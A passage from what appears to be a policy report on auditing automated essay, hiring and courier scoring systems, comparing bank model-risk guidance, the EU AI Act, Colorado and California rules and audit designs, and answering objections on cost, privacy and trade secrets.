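The current version is in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued jointly on 17 April. According to the guidance, the challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". They should be involved from the model's development through to its monitoring in use.

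The third condition is often missing from checks on automated scores. The students who searched employers' websites in New York City had no power over the employers, and the English learners' advocates in a state like Texas can't stop a results release. An exam agency could copy the banks by letting a small team, separate from the one that bought the engine, hold back results until it was satisfied. Another practice in the guidance, keeping an inventory of all models in use, might have helped Foodinho, whose staff didn't know what one of its courier ratings meant.

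The team would still work for the operator, and its managers could ignore it or cut its budget. Banks have a further reason to take such teams seriously, because bad models can lose them money. The guidance defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences". An exam board may lose nothing when its engine marks a pupil too low, nor may a platform that scores a courier too low but has plenty of others.

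The 2026 guidance is also weaker than the version it replaced. The 2011 version called for reviewing each model at least once a year, while the new one leaves the timing to the bank. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, which now scores many essays. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

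### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many systems that score students and workers as "high-risk". In education, these include systems that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned. In employment, they include systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour. Foodinho's excellence score would probably qualify, and so would the essay engines in this report's American cases if an EU country used them.

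The company that develops such a system, which the act calls the provider, must:

- manage the risks and use suitable training and test data;
- keep technical documents, and design the system to record its activity automatically;
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state the level and how it measured it in the instructions;
- design the system so that people can oversee and override it;
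- monitor how the system performs after sale, and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules.

The exam board, employer or platform using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. People who suffer significant effects from a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision, but the act doesn't entitle them to a second score.

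#### How much providers assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system for education or employment, the provider checks its own documents and procedures against the EU's AI Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies. No outside body has to test the system, although some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits do need an outside assessment.

National authorities can investigate later, demand documents and, if other methods fail, inspect the source code. They can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the act sets no deadline for inspecting a particular system and no minimum level of agreement with human scorers, so a provider could report a mediocre quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and argue that it was appropriate for the purpose.

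Users must normally keep the automatic records for at least six months, but the Platform Work Directive allows two years between evaluations. A platform could therefore lawfully delete most of the records before the evaluators needed them, unless another law required it to keep them.

#### The later start date

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date for education and employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the start date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. That gives companies a reason to launch before that date and to describe later updates as minor.

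### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It dropped a duty for companies to take reasonable care and the requirement for yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It requires no audits or re-scoring of a sample, so it relies mainly on challenges by the people affected.

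Colorado's law covers decisions about jobs, education and several other services if an automated score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This is much broader than New York City's test. An employer that gives software 35% of the weight and a recruiter another 35% can avoid the city's law, but probably not Colorado's.

Two gaps matter for the people in earlier cases. The employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a platform could argue that they don't protect self-employed couriers. And most schools can rely on their existing procedures for student records and complaints if these offer a reasonable way to ask for corrections and reconsideration.

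#### From rejection to review

In the earlier case, hiring software read a woman's ten years of experience as one. If a Colorado employer rejected her on 4 January 2027, it would have to explain the software's role within 30 days, by 3 February. She could then correct the dates and ask a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent "commercially reasonable". The reviewer would have to look at the relevant evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply accept the software's output.

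She can't demand a correction to the score itself, because the law excludes scores, predictions and opinions from the right to correction. If all the facts about her were right but the software weighted them badly, human review would be her only remedy under this law.

The state's attorney general must add detailed rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a reviewer who did not make the original decision and, where feasible, does not work under the person who did. The reviewer could not use automated decision software. The employer would have to show the applicant her score if it was one of the main reasons for the rejection, and answer a request for review within 45 days. If she asked on 8 February, the answer could come as late as 25 March, 80 days after the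 rejection. The draft would suspend a rejection during the review "where possible", but few employers are likely to hold a vacancy open that long.

One example in the draft would weaken the review considerably. In it, a shop's software refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was too low. The reviewer can stop there without looking at the evidence behind the score. Under the same approach, someone reviewing an essay engine's score could confirm that the engine had run normally and never read the essay. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October.

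#### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. The legislature assumed the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post in the first budget year and provided $46,190. With so little capacity, the state will probably depend on complaints, as New York City did.

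The law does help with two problems from earlier cases. Developers must tell their customers about important updates, so a customer could re-score a sample when the software changes. Developers and users must also keep compliance records for at least three years, so an outsider would have a better chance of checking old decisions than the couriers had after Foodinho deleted its data.

In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the company xAI could delay the law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

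California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and cover only software that makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for software used only to assess people's ability for admission or hiring, if it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. That exception covers much of the software that most needs checking. Without the kind of evidence an audit would provide, an applicant would struggle to show that the software doesn't work.

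### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who selects the checker | What the checker can see | What must follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring audits | The employer | Results by group, sometimes from other employers | Publication |
| Gujarat's trial system | The researchers, at random | The plant's emissions | A report to the regulator, which can punish the plant |
| Effective challenge | The bank | The model and its data, though less for bought-in models | A change, if managers respect the challengers' standing |
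| EU AI Act | The provider checks itself | Everything | Correction or withdrawal of the system |
| Colorado's human review | The company that made the decision | The evidence in one case and the main factors behind the score | A new decision, if the reviewer overrides the first |
| England's exam reviews | The exam board, under Ofqual's rules | The student's script and the original mark | A corrected mark and a search for others affected |

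No row combines an independent choice of checker, full access and a duty to repair the whole system. The EU AI Act has the strongest duty to repair, but it leaves the first judgement to the company that would have to pay for the repairs. In Gujarat's system, independently chosen auditors could only report their findings.

For a state exam, it could work to assign auditors at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy, and set a limit beyond which the agency must investigate and re-score. If the agency also runs the exam, as in Texas, it shouldn't run the levy, but the legislature's auditors could. New York's state comptroller has a similar role, and its staff found far more potential violations than the city's enforcement agency did in the same companies' audits.

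Crossing the limit should trigger an investigation before any automatic penalty, because a sample can cross it by chance. If the penalty came first, the operator would have a strong reason to dispute every sample, and perhaps to build an engine that does well on the auditor's measure but worse on everything else.

### Objections and replies

#### Cost

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado has not estimated what its rules would cost businesses and would publish the final rules only shortly before companies had to follow them. Crenshaw wants at least 12 months' notice or a grace period, and dismisses the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" because it doesn't bind anyone. The complaint about timing is fair.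 At the same hearing, the privacy group EPIC argued for stronger rules.

Re-scoring a sample need not cost much in a large programme. Texas sets eight essays a year across its grades, and the state charges districts $50 to re-score one. If outsiders re-scored 784 responses to each essay at that price, the bill would be about $314,000. That is roughly 3% of the $9.8 million a year Texas expected to save by using the engine, or about ten cents for each reading test. Extra samples for small groups would raise the cost, but it would probably still be a modest share of the saving.

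A platform with 300 couriers can't spread costs like this, but it makes so few decisions that an outsider might be able to review every suspension.

#### Too few qualified auditors

According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's register of AI auditors as "premature", arguing that there were no objective standards for judging their work. A supporter of the bill answered that businesses already depend on audited accounts. That comparison partly supports the Chamber's objection, because accountants agreed on rules long before AI auditors had any.

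Much of the work of checking scoring systems is more familiar, though. Comparing an engine's scores with people's takes trained examiners and a statistician, and exam boards have employed both for decades. Inspecting an engine's training data or code takes rarer skills. A regulator could start with blind re-scoring and add the deeper inspections as more auditors became available. Registers also cost money, and California's agency expected its programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill.

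#### Privacy

Essays, CVs and couriers' records can reveal a great deal about people, and if they are sent to another organisation, they could leak from there too. Removing names helps, but a pupil's essay may still describe a family illness or name a school. An auditor can reduce the risk by working on the operator's premises or through a secure connection, and by seeing only the sample.

Checking whether scoring errors differ between groups requires sensitive information, such as race or disability. The EU's 2026 amendments give companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An auditor could receive the group labels separately from the essays, so that scorers never see the labels.

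#### Trade secrets

Scoring companies don't want competitors to see how their engines work. This is a weak reason to refuse a re-score, because the auditor needs the work and its score, not the code. In their guidance on models bought from vendors, bank regulators similarly accept that vendors may withhold code or data, but still expect banks to monitor whether the results are accurate.

Secrecy matters more when outsiders want to know why an engine makes errors or must repeat a calculation like Houston's value-added scores, but a confidentiality agreement can usually cover those cases. Colorado takes a middle course by requiring that reviewers understand the main factors behind a score without seeing the source code.

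#### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for problems. In Gujarat's original system, the regulator kept receiving readings just below the limit, so its records showed almost no pollution problem. Readers can similarly mistake a hiring tool's good impact ratio for evidence that its scores are accurate.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, California's verification law sensibly treats the fact that the system went through an approved kind of audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The state must also publish a statement that its audit criteria are not an endorsement of any system. These provisions give companies less reason to buy an easy audit as legal protection, though they can still use one in their advertising.

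A regulator could require each audit to list the faults it could not have detected. An auditor who found no serious errors in a sample of 300 essays, for example, might list first that up to 1% of all scores could still be seriously wrong.
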